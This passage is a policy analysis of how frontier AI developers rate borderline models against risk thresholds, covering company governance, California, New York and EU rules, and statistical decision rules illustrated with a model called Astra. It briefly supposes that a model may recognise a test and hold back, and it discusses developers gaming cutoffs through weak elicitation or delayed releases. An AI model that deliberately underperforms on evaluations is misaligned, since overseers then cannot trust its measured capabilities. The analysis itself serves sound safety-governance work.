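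The "cannot rule out" tier that AI developers have improvised has a similar weakness. By contrast, outsiders can at least read what Google DeepMind's tracked levels require. In both fields, an intermediate tier replaces one boundary with two, and a project or model can fall close to either.

### Crowding just under a line

Any fixed cutoff gives people a reason to stay on its favourable side. In France, many labour regulations apply only to firms with 50 or more employees. In *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016) found unusually many firms just below that size and a steep drop at 50. Some firms had stayed smaller than they would have without the rules, and the economists estimated that this made the economy less productive.

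Crowding can also work against the purpose of a rule. Japan set fuel economy targets to save fuel, but made them easier, in steps, for heavier cars, which use more fuel. A small increase in weight could therefore move a car to an easier target. In *The Economics of Attribute-Based Regulation* (2018), Ito and Sallee estimated that carmakers responded by adding an average of 110 kilograms to about 10% of cars.

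Banks, by contrast, usually keep their capital well above the minimum ratios. A firm can decide exactly how many people to employ, but a bank can't predict its losses, and a bad quarter could push it into a lower capital category. People seem to stay close to a threshold when they can precisely control the number being measured, and to keep their distance when that number is noisy and the penalty for crossing the threshold is large.

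AI developers are somewhere between these cases. They can't train a model to score exactly one point below a cutoff. But they can decide how hard to try to bring out its abilities, and they could stop while its score is still below the cutoff. There is no evidence that AI models crowd near cutoffs the way the French and Japanese data show, and too few models have published scores near a cutoff for anyone to detect crowding.

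California faced a version of this problem, because a county that tested fewer people would find fewer cases and might reach a looser tier. The state responded by multiplying each larger county's case rate by a factor that depended on how much it tested. In the final version of the rules, if *t* is the county's testing rate and *m* is the state median,

factor = 1 − 0.5 × (*t* − *m*) / *m* when *t* is between *m* and 2*m*,

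factor = 1 + 0.4 × (*m* − *t*) / *m* when *t* is below *m*.

A county that found 8 cases per 100,000 while testing at twice the median rate counted as having 4, and counties that tested even more kept the same factor of 0.5. A county that found 8 while testing at half the median rate counted as having 9.6. The state waived the penalty for low testing where fewer than 3.5% of tests were positive, since those counties had less need to test. Because the factor changed gradually, no county could gain much by changing its testing slightly. The method depended on the state knowing how many tests each county ran, and AI developers rarely publish equally complete information about how they tried to elicit a model's abilities.

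## Who decides an unclear case, and what does the law require?

When test results are unclear, the company that built the model decides which tier it belongs in. A public supervisor can override an American bank's calculation of its own capital ratios, but AI developers have no such supervisor. Recent laws mostly require the company to publish how it will decide and to follow what it published.

### Inside the three companies

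Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, staff compile the test results into a report for the Safety Advisory Group, which recommends a rating and safeguards. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision. Company leaders appoint the group's members and chair to renewable one-year terms. Those leaders can also decide without the group, so it cannot block a decision by delaying.

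The board is the main check on OpenAI's leaders, and its Safety and Security Committee can review their decisions and demand reports. The board can reverse a decision, but leaders don't need its approval to rate a borderline model. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of OpenAI's restructuring, writes that the committee "supposedly" has an effective right of approval, including the power to halt releases.

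In August 2026, accounts differed over who prepares the evidence at OpenAI. The Financial Times reported that the company had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, and divided the work by subject among existing teams. OpenAI denied this and said that its research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and self-improvement reported to its head of safety (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). Because a danger can arise from abilities in several domains, someone has to see all these results together, and on OpenAI's account that person is the head of safety.

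At Anthropic, internal experts draft a Risk Report and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead. The officer also makes "judgment calls on policy interpretation". The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust usually learn of the decision afterwards, but Anthropic's policy requires their approval if the decision relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models already pose similar risks. The policy has no matching rule for a decision that relies heavily on an unclear test result.

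Anthropic's employees have some power to object. At least 200 of them receive the unredacted report, and any employee can anonymously report a suspected breach of the policy. At least one board member must receive any complaint about the Responsible Scaling Officer.

Google DeepMind publishes the least about its decisions. Under its framework, an "appropriate governance function" decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, but the company doesn't name that function. Its *Responsibility & Safety* page describes two internal bodies that might be involved. The Responsibility and Safety Council, co-chaired by the chief operating officer, reviews projects against the company's AI principles. The AGI Safety Council, led by co-founder Shane Legg, recommends safety measures against extreme risks (Google DeepMind, 2025). The company doesn't state whether either council can stop a release.

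| Question | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who recommends? | Safety Advisory Group | Internal experts, through the Risk Report | Not specified |
| Who decides? | Chief executive or a designated person | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | An unnamed "governance function" |
| Who can object? | The board can reverse a decision | The board and trust must approve some decisions; the trust can order an outside review | Not specified, beyond "escalation procedures" |
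| Who changes the framework? | Leadership, on the group's recommendation | The board, after consulting the trust | Unnamed "corporate governance bodies" review changes |
| What does the public see? | Test results and reasons for major releases, sometimes redacted | A redacted Risk Report every three to six months, and analyses of much more capable models in between | Model cards, and separate reports on some models |

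### When outsiders see the evidence

Outside organisations often test a model before its release, as Irregular and SecureBio did with Astra. Testers report what the model did in certain tests, but reviewing the company's decision would mean looking at all the evidence and judging whether the company had put the model in the right tier.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group can choose to ask independent experts for an opinion on the evidence before it makes a recommendation. Google DeepMind consults outside experts "as needed". Anthropic usually gets comments from trusted outsiders before its executives approve a Risk Report, but its formal external review starts later. Reviewers receive the report within a week of the board and the trust receiving it, and Anthropic asks them to comment publicly within 30 days, so their comments can appear more than five weeks after the executives' decision. Anthropic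 hopes to complete these reviews before the board and the trust see the report, but has not promised to.

Important decisions can take less than 30 days. OpenAI announced its doubts about Astra on 7 August 2026 and released the model on 3 September. A 30-day review that began with the announcement would have ended three days after the release. For a review to influence a decision like this, the reviewer would have to see results as they came in, or the company would have to wait for the review to finish.

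Anthropic must have a heavily redacted report reviewed externally if it has accepted that the model has reached its AI research threshold. If the company is unsure and decides that the model is below the threshold, the review is optional, although the trust can request one.

### The incentive problem

The people who interpret an unclear result work for a company that gains from releasing the model. They don't need to be dishonest for this to affect the decision. The break-even probability for precautionary safeguards is *C* / (*C* + *L*), where *C* is the cost of a false alarm and *L* is the harm prevented. If a company bears all of *C* but only a share *s* of *L*, its own break-even probability is

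*C* / (*C* + *sL*).

The table shows the effect when *L* is 99 times *C*.

| Share of the harm that the company bears | Probability at which safeguards pay off for the company |
|---|---|
| 100% | 1% |
| 10% | 9% |
| 1% | 50% |

If a model had a 5% chance of being over the threshold, the public would want the safeguards, but a company that bore a tenth of the harm would lose money on them. The gap between the public's interests and the company's may be smaller in practice, because users bear some of the burden of unnecessary safeguards and many employees care about harm to others. Legal liability and damage to the company's reputation also increase the share of the harm that the company bears.

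The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) recommends ending the power of OpenAI's leaders to override the Safety Advisory Group. That would help, but the leaders would still choose the group's members. The index also criticises Google DeepMind because it is unclear which internal body could halt a release independently of the company's executives.

Developers can reply that they have often chosen the higher tier on weak evidence. Anthropic did so with Claude Opus 4, and OpenAI with ChatGPT agent. Coulton (2025) reported in December that OpenAI was assuming new models could pose a High risk. Caution has also been expensive. OpenAI wrote in August 2026 that stricter security rules for its research had caused "great cost and delays", although it adopted them partly because of the Hugging Face break-in.

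Developers also know their models best. They can test versions without safeguards, watch how their own staff use a model and examine its training data. Outsiders often see only total scores, which aren't enough even to calculate the measurement error properly.

The first reply shows that companies don't always follow their commercial incentives. But the public record is incomplete, because companies announce their precautions, while a model they wrongly cleared would look the same as one they rightly cleared. Several of the cautious decisions also came when the safeguards were ready, which made those decisions easier to make. Astra is stronger evidence in the developers' favor, because OpenAI held back work on it before deciding on a rating.

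The second reply, that developers know their own models best, is a good reason for them to run the tests and explain the results, but not for them to make the final decision. Banks know their own loans better than their supervisors do, and supervisors can still overrule them.

### The European safety margin

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models. Developers can show that they comply by signing a Code of Practice, which the EU published in July 2025. Signatories promise a "state-of-the-art" safety framework, which the code defines as one that "goes beyond best practice", as quoted by METR (2025).

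The code covers borderline models more directly than the American laws do. For the code's main categories of risk, a developer must define "systemic risk tiers" based on what models can do. The tiers must be "measurable" and include at least one that the model has not reached. Anthropic had made a similar promise, to define the next level before reaching it, but dropped it in March 2025.

When the developer decides whether a risk is acceptable, it must also include a "safety margin". The margin has to be appropriate to the risk and allow for three kinds of uncertainty:

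- The model may become more capable after the assessment, for example because users give it better tools.
- The assessment may be wrong, for example because testers did not bring out the model's full ability.
- The safeguards may fail, for example because someone gets around them.

A guard band based only on the number of test questions would therefore be too narrow, because it would cover only part of the second kind. A developer that cleared a model just because its score was one point below a cutoff would have left no margin. The code doesn't specify how large the margin should be, so the developer chooses it, and the European Commission can then question whether it was appropriate.

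Google DeepMind's framework lists similar uncertainties, including capability gains after an assessment and safeguards that someone might disable. But it lists them as factors its assessments "could" consider, which is weaker than the code's requirement.

From August 2026, the AI Act, as adopted in 2024, allows the Commission to fine these developers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission does not appear to have fined anyone over a safety margin.

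### OpenAI's framework for regulators

OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026 to meet its obligations in California and the EU. OpenAI (2026) said that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach, and that the new document applied the relevant parts of that framework to specific legal duties.

In the new document, OpenAI promises to incorporate "appropriate safety margins". It gives the example of treating models as over a threshold when it was "unable to rule out" that they had reached it. This "cannot rule out" tier is missing from the Preparedness Framework but now appears in a document written for regulators. However, OpenAI is describing what it has done in the past, and doesn't promise to do the same next time.

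The document also sets a much lower threshold for severe harm than the Preparedness Framework. It covers risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage in a single incident, whereas the Framework's threshold is thousands of casualties or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. But OpenAI did not lower the tiers to match, and the upper two for biology and cybersecurity describe almost the same capabilities as the Framework's High and Critical. A model in the lowest tier could therefore still pose a risk that the document is meant to cover.

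OpenAI rated Astra Critical in cybersecurity, which corresponds to Tier 3, the highest tier in the May document. The EU code requires a tier that the model has not reached, so OpenAI would apparently have to define a fourth.

In the EU, the board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary oversees these risks. The document doesn't explain what would happen if that board disagreed with the chief executive about a borderline model.

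### When a published framework becomes a legal promise

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Developers choose their own thresholds, but they must describe how they set them and how they assess models against them. The California Attorney General enforces the law, as the website TensorFeed notes. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, but *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) points out that it is legally unclear what counts as violating a framework.

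Vague wording in a company policy can therefore become a legal question. The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex was partly about whether one requirement in OpenAI's framework depended on another. A court might also have to decide how many systems are "many", or when help to a novice becomes "meaningful". SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about following a framework, unless they are reasonable and made in good faith. This exception would probably cover an honest mistake about a borderline model, but it wouldn't excuse a failure to apply safeguards that the framework clearly required.

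A law that penalizes companies for breaking their commitments also gives them a reason to make fewer. OpenAI now designates the Frontier Governance Framework as its framework under SB 53, and that document contains neither the list of safeguards at issue in the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute nor the default halt for Critical models. A similar complaint might therefore be harder to bring today. However, OpenAI also says that the two frameworks "together describe" its practices, so a court could read them together. Anthropic calls its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary and addresses SB 53's requirements in separate documents.

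The fines are too small to change the incentives much. SB 53's main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so a $1 million fine is less than a day's revenue for any of them. The EU's fine of 3% of annual revenue equals about 11 days' revenue. A public finding that a company had broken its own safety rules might do more damage than California's fine.

New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, also requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it. It takes effect in January 2027, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Williams and Freund note that both state laws and the EU's rules build on the companies' voluntary frameworks. The laws therefore share some of the frameworks' gaps.

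California does not appear to have penalised any developer for breaking its own framework, and no court has ruled on how much judgment a framework can leave to the company. Three proposals in Congress, none of which is law, could take the final decision away from developers. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), all three would let the government block dangerous models, and one, the MONITOR Act, would require government approval before an advanced model is released.

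### How outsiders grade the frameworks

Stelling and colleagues, most of them at the nonprofit SaferAI, compared twelve companies' frameworks with risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored each framework on 65 weighted criteria and published a quotation and their reasons for every score. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted the best practice among the twelve for each criterion would have scored 54%.

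| Area | Best practice across all companies | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | 75% | 20% |
| Safeguards and monitoring | 54% | 21% |
| Identifying risks | 47% | 16% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 39% | 17% |

Every company scored below 25% on defining its risk tolerance, the probability and severity of harm it would accept. Without a stated tolerance, a developer can't justify where it sets its thresholds or how much doubt should put a model in the higher tier. The researchers also found that thresholds often used subjective words such as "severe" without measurable conditions.

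The study measures what companies wrote down, so a careful company with a short framework would score badly. The researchers acknowledge that they scored whether a framework contained commitments, not how good they were, and that scoring involved judgment. The study dates from December 2025, before Anthropic and Google DeepMind issued their current frameworks and OpenAI wrote its document for regulators.

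In the Future of Life Institute's more recent index, a panel of seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June 2026. Anthropic's safety framework received a B−, OpenAI's a C+, Google DeepMind's a C and Meta's a C−. The other five received a D or lower. The panel wanted the leading companies to replace vague thresholds with measurable ones, and criticised several for weakening earlier promises to pause.

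These grades are harder to check than SaferAI's scores, because the panelists chose their own weights and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential. The panel also included the president of Encode, whose general counsel had publicly criticised OpenAI in the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute. Still, both assessments ranked Anthropic first and found the companies' thresholds too vague.

In SaferAI's study, the gap between the median and the best practice was widest in governance. The median score for having an executive in charge of risk was zero, and seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit. A company could immediately name someone to decide borderline cases, even though measuring a model's uplift may take years of research.

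## Could a framework write explicit rules for borderline models?

Before testing a model, a developer could write rules for borderline cases that state how it will combine conflicting results and how much doubt it will accept. GPT-6 Astra's biology scores show how much can depend on the wording of such rules.

### One set of scores, nine rules

Four tests provide evidence on whether Astra reaches OpenAI's High threshold in biology. A rule for combining their results must specify when a model has crossed a test's threshold and how many of these thresholds it must cross to be rated High.

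The simplest way to judge a single test is to compare the score with the cutoff. A cautious developer could instead treat the cutoff as crossed unless the model's whole 95% interval lies below it, so that uncertain results count towards the higher tier. A developer that required strict proof could treat the cutoff as crossed only if the whole interval lies above it. The table uses scores that count refusals as correct, with two-sided Wilson intervals.

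| Test | Cutoff | Score | Interval | Plain score | Cautious | Strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 63.1% | 58–68% | Crossed | Crossed | Crossed |
| ProtocolQA | 54% | 45.4% | 36.3–54.8% | Not crossed | Crossed | Not crossed |
| Tacit knowledge | 80% | 90.0% | 79.9–95.3% | Crossed | Crossed | Not crossed |
| TroubleshootingBench | 36.4% | 63.5% | 56–71% | Crossed | Crossed | Crossed |
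| Tests crossed | | | | 3 | 4 | 2 |

The verdict then depends on how many crossed tests the developer requires.

| Tests required | Plain score | Cautious | Strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any | High | High | High |
| A majority | High | High | Not High |
| All | Not High | High | Not High |

Under the "any" rule, the developer reaches the same verdict however it treats measurement error, because Astra scores far above two of the cutoffs. Under other rules, the verdict can depend on ProtocolQA and the tacit knowledge test, whose cutoffs fall inside the intervals by less than one percentage point.

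These verdicts are meant to illustrate the rules, not to re-rate the model. OpenAI also had evidence from red-teaming, outside tests and earlier laboratory studies, which would not count under any of the nine rules.

The outcome could depend on small details, such as the type of interval and the choice of tests. With one-sided 95% intervals, three tests count as crossed under both the cautious and strict standards, the same number as in the plain comparison. If OpenAI retires the two tests it considers nearly saturated, a majority rule based on plain scores would move Astra out of High even though the model had not changed.

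### Putting a price on each mistake

A rule that counts tests ignores how bad each kind of mistake would be. A developer could instead write the break-even point for precautionary safeguards into its rule for classifying models. It would treat a threshold as crossed when the probability that the model has crossed it exceeds the harm from a false alarm divided by the combined harm from a false alarm and a miss. If a miss is 20 times as harmful as a false alarm, the cutoff is 1 / (1 + 20), or about 5%.

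Other fields use the same rule. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) applies it to computer security alerts, and adds that very uncertain alerts should go to a person even if they fall slightly below the threshold. *A Hybrid Statistical Learning Framework for Capability-Based Decision Support in Manufacturing* (2026) notes that guard bands can roughly approximate the rule.

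ProtocolQA shows how a cost ratio translates into a guard band. The table gives the score a model must stay below to count as clear, assuming the errors follow a bell curve and the developer knows nothing else about the model.

| Cost of a miss, relative to a false alarm | Highest acceptable probability | Limit, allowing for the choice of questions | Limit, allowing also for error in the cutoff |
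|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 54% | 54% |
| 4 | 20% | 50% | 48% |
| 20 | 4.8% | 46% | 43% |
| 99 | 1% | 43% | 38% |

Limits set by treating a miss as 20 times as bad as a false alarm are almost the same as those from an ordinary one-sided 95% margin. A developer that uses such a margin is in effect treating a miss as 19 times as bad as a false alarm, perhaps without meaning to.

People will disagree about how much harm to expect, because nobody can measure the harm from an attack that hasn't happened, and a company may count less of it than the public would. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) identifies three value judgments behind any limit on risk: how to weigh harms against benefits, how much the cost of safeguards should count, and how to deal with uncertainty about all of these.

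A developer could narrow the dispute by publishing its verdict for a range of cost ratios. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026), a study of how to allocate donated kidneys, fixed seven such ratios in advance, from 0.1 to 9. The developer could also report the ratio at which its verdict changes. For Astra on ProtocolQA, that ratio is about 27 if the choice of questions is the only source of uncertainty and about 9 if the cutoff is uncertain too.

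The probability is just as contestable, because it depends on what the developer believed before the test. Suppose a result is three times as likely from a model below the threshold as from one above it. A developer that initially put the chance of the model being above the threshold at 50% would lower it to 25%, while one that started at 10% would lower it to 3.6%. With a limit of 5%, the first developer's estimate would be over the limit and the second's would be under it. The ProtocolQA calculation also covers only the chance that Astra's true score is above the cutoff. The chance that Astra can meaningfully help a novice build a weapon could be much higher or lower.

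*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) calculates how much evidence is needed under the rule that weighs how bad each mistake would be, when a model gives no harmful answers in a test. Suppose a regulator considers releasing an unsafe model 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and starts with even odds that the model is unsafe. If an unsafe model would answer 1% of the prompts harmfully and an acceptable one 0.5%, the regulator needs 915 harmless answers in a row. If both rates are a hundred times lower, the regulator needs 92,097. A clean result on a few hundred prompts is therefore very weak evidence about rare harms.

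Skilled testers can produce stronger evidence with fewer attempts. In one of Kaur's examples, a team trying to draw out harmful answers would succeed in 90% of attempts against an unsafe model and 10% against an acceptable one. Each independent failure divides the odds that the model is unsafe by nine, so three failures divide them by 729. Those rates are illustrative, and testers would have to estimate the 90% on a model known to have the dangerous ability. If the new model recognises the test and holds back, the failures are weaker evidence than calculated.

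### Turning vague wording into numbers

In an early paper from 2024, Koessler and colleagues were wary of making such calculations binding. They discussed risk thresholds, which directly limit the acceptable probability of a given level of harm. In US aviation, for example, failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing should occur less than once in a billion flight hours. They recommended that AI companies use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds but base decisions mainly on the capability thresholds, because estimates of AI risk were too unreliable to be the sole basis of a strict rule.

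Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, build on that advice. They try to turn the companies' different wordings into shared minimum values that an auditor could check, while leaving each company free to be stricter. For misuse, they divide a threat into routes and estimate for each one

expected harm = number of attempts × chance of success × harm per success.

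Their baseline for password phishing, for instance, is 80 million attempts a year with a 10% success rate and $10,000 of harm per success, which comes to $80 billion a year. They compare the total harm with and without AI, adjust for how widely the developer releases the model, and look for a test whose scores track the chance that an attempt succeeds.

The test chosen for cybersecurity is a 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network. A model crosses the lowest minimum value when its rate of completing the whole attack is "distinguishable from zero", using at most 100 million tokens and a number of trials fixed in advance. Claude Opus 4.6 completed the attack in none of its ten attempts, GPT-5.5 in two and Claude Mythos Preview in six. OpenAI rated GPT-5.5 High and added safeguards. Mythos Preview did better, but Anthropic's policy had no cybersecurity threshold. A shared minimum would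 have required stronger safeguards for both GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview.

A single lucky run can still decide the result under this rule. Anterola and colleagues try to prevent this by requiring the lower end of a Clopper–Pearson interval, a standard interval for success rates, to be above zero, but one success always raises it above zero. With one success in ten runs, the lower end is about 0.25%.

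The rule therefore amounts to "any success", so a model's chance of crossing the boundary depends heavily on the number of trials. A model that succeeds 5% of the time has a 40% chance of crossing in 10 trials and a 79% chance in 30. A model with no successes in ten trials could still have a true success rate as high as 26%, at one-sided 95% confidence. If the lower end of the confidence interval had to exceed 1%, a model would need two successes in ten to cross. However, someone would then have to justify the 1%, and the researchers chose a yes-or-no boundary partly to avoid justifying a number.

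Anterola and colleagues' harm estimate is much rougher. They put the additional harm from public access to a model like Mythos Preview at about $68 billion a year. To bring that below $1 billion, safeguards would have to reduce effective exposure to about 1.5% of the public level. They describe these figures as illustrative because many of the inputs are their own estimates, but the minimum value for the network attack does not depend on those estimates.

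In biology, the procedure produced no usable minimum. No available test was at once unsaturated, widely validated and broad enough to cover the whole path to an attack, and sophisticated biological attacks are too rare to calibrate a model against. Existing threshold wording could not fill the gap either. According to Anterola and colleagues, Anthropic said in April 2026 that "many models already" provided significant help under a literal reading of its threshold for novel weapons. Anthropic thought this reading did not match the risk it had in mind, and it rewrote the threshold the next month. Applying the old wording mechanically would have been predictable, but some models would have crossed the threshold even though Anthropic did not think they posed the risk it was meant to capture.

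For AI research, the proposed minimum is progress at least five times as fast as the earlier trend for at least three months. The figure for Mythos Preview was about 2.7 times. This rule is easy to check, but it can miss a larger acceleration that is spread over more time. Progress at three times the earlier pace for a year would not meet the minimum, even though it adds two extra years' worth of progress, compared with one extra year's worth from five times the pace for three months.

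Because the rate is calculated from release dates, a company could also stay below the limit by delaying a release. A model that would exactly meet the fivefold limit if released after 100 days would be at about 3.8 times if released 30 days later. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge that companies could do this and suggest outside audits.

Jackson and colleagues object to yes-or-no cutoffs because they hide how likely each outcome is. Their Bayesian networks would instead give a probability for each level of risk. A small example shows how evidence moves through one. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a model can write expert-level phishing emails, and that filters let 10% of all phishing emails through. Recipients click on 54% of the expert-level emails that arrive and 12% of ordinary ones, rates that Jackson and colleagues cite from an experiment. The chance that an email succeeds is

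0.1 × (0.5 × 0.54 + 0.5 × 0.12) = 3.3%.

If a new test raises the probability of expert-level writing to 90%, the result rises to 5.0%. If better filters then halve the share of emails that get through, the result falls to 2.5%, even though the model is as capable as before.

A developer could use such a probability in the cost-based rule, and could replace a saturated test without redefining the threshold. However, Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that there is no standard method for turning test results into probabilities. They also think that statistics can't determine the point at which a risk becomes intolerable, and that society has to decide it.

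### The case for rules and the case for judgment

With written rules, a developer knows what result will trigger a safeguard and can start building it early, and outsiders can check whether the developer followed the rules. Rules are also harder to bend when a release is pending. Koessler and colleagues expect fixed limits to prevent motivated reasoning about how much risk is acceptable. *SARC* (2026), a proposed design for controlling AI agents, treats a check as incomplete unless its designers declare in advance how it balances false alarms against misses. If OpenAI had promised to follow the result of the majority of its biology tests, clearing Astra would have been an obvious breach instead of a permitted use of discretion.

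The main practical objection to explicit rules is that tests quickly become outdated. In July 2026, Anterola and colleagues listed TroubleshootingBench as a new test that models had not saturated. By September, OpenAI was considering retiring it. A rule that names particular tests may need revision with almost every major model, and each revision gives the developer another chance to change the threshold.

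A company could also game fixed numbers by running fewer trials, choosing a lower token limit or delaying a release, without making its model safer. Koessler and colleagues warn that risk thresholds could similarly encourage companies to produce artificially low risk estimates. Judgment is harder to game this way because a reviewer can ask why a developer ran only ten trials. A reviewer can also consider evidence that the rule's writers didn't anticipate, such as months of public use without serious harm. But a developer that judges its own model can also find reasons to dismiss an unwelcome result.

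A rule that moves doubtful models up a tier would stop developers from benefiting from weak evidence. In *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, Toh and Jain (2026) propose a similar rule for deciding who may use an AI system. They rate systems on four scales, including capability and autonomy, and the highest rating decides the tier. If a developer has not yet demonstrated the safety that a system's tier requires, the system can go one tier higher until the developer supplies the evidence.

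A default-up clause works only if evidence can return a model to the lower tier. Saturated tests can't show that a strong model belongs there, so a clause that relied on them would put every new model in the higher tier and keep it there. If the clause applied at each threshold, a model could also move from High to Critical because of doubt. Users would face extra restrictions, and the tiers would no longer distinguish between models. Reviewers would also suffer, as *SARC* warns that sending people too many cases makes them less reliable through alert fatigue.

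### Which borrowed rules would work for AI?

Many of the borrowed rules require knowing how large the error is, but AI developers seldom know how much weak elicitation has lowered a score. Because this error mostly makes scores too low, a low score also needs a larger margin for error than a high one.

| Borrowed rule | Does it carry over? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Guard band that favours the higher tier | Partly | It covers sampling error, but covers weak elicitation only if the developer has measured its effect |
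| Guard band that favours the lower tier | Poorly | It gives a model the benefit of the doubt when its score is probably too low |
| Repeating a borderline test | Only with new methods | The same prompts and token limit would repeat the same error |
| Wider inquiry near the line, as in *Hall v. Florida* | Well | It works even when the error is only roughly known, but the developer needs other evidence and an interim rule |
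| The worst indicator decides | Sometimes | It suits tests of separate dangers, but causes needless false alarms when several tests measure one skill |
| Supervisors may only make the rating stricter | Well | It doesn't depend on knowing the error, but it needs a supervisor independent of the developer |
| Waiting for repeated good results before relaxing | Partly | A second low score adds little if both tests underestimate the model in the same way |
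| Default to a safe state | Well for missing tiers | A developer can hold back a release, but needs some way to end the delay |

The rules that carry over best specify what happens while a model's tier is unknown, rather than which score settles it. A developer could combine several of these rules. If the interval on any test reached that test's cutoff, the higher tier's safeguards would apply immediately, and the developer would have a fixed period to gather a different kind of evidence, such as a laboratory trial. An outside reviewer could keep the safeguards in place longer but could not remove them early. If the new evidence did not settle the question either, the reviewer would choose the next test so that the developer could not pick an easy one.

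This rule would change little at first for biology at the High level, because OpenAI already applies High safeguards to its leading models. The main addition would be the laboratory trial. At the Critical level, the rule could delay development because of one uncertain score, and the cutoffs are based mostly on expert opinion. A developer would have good reason to improve those tests before committing to act on their results.
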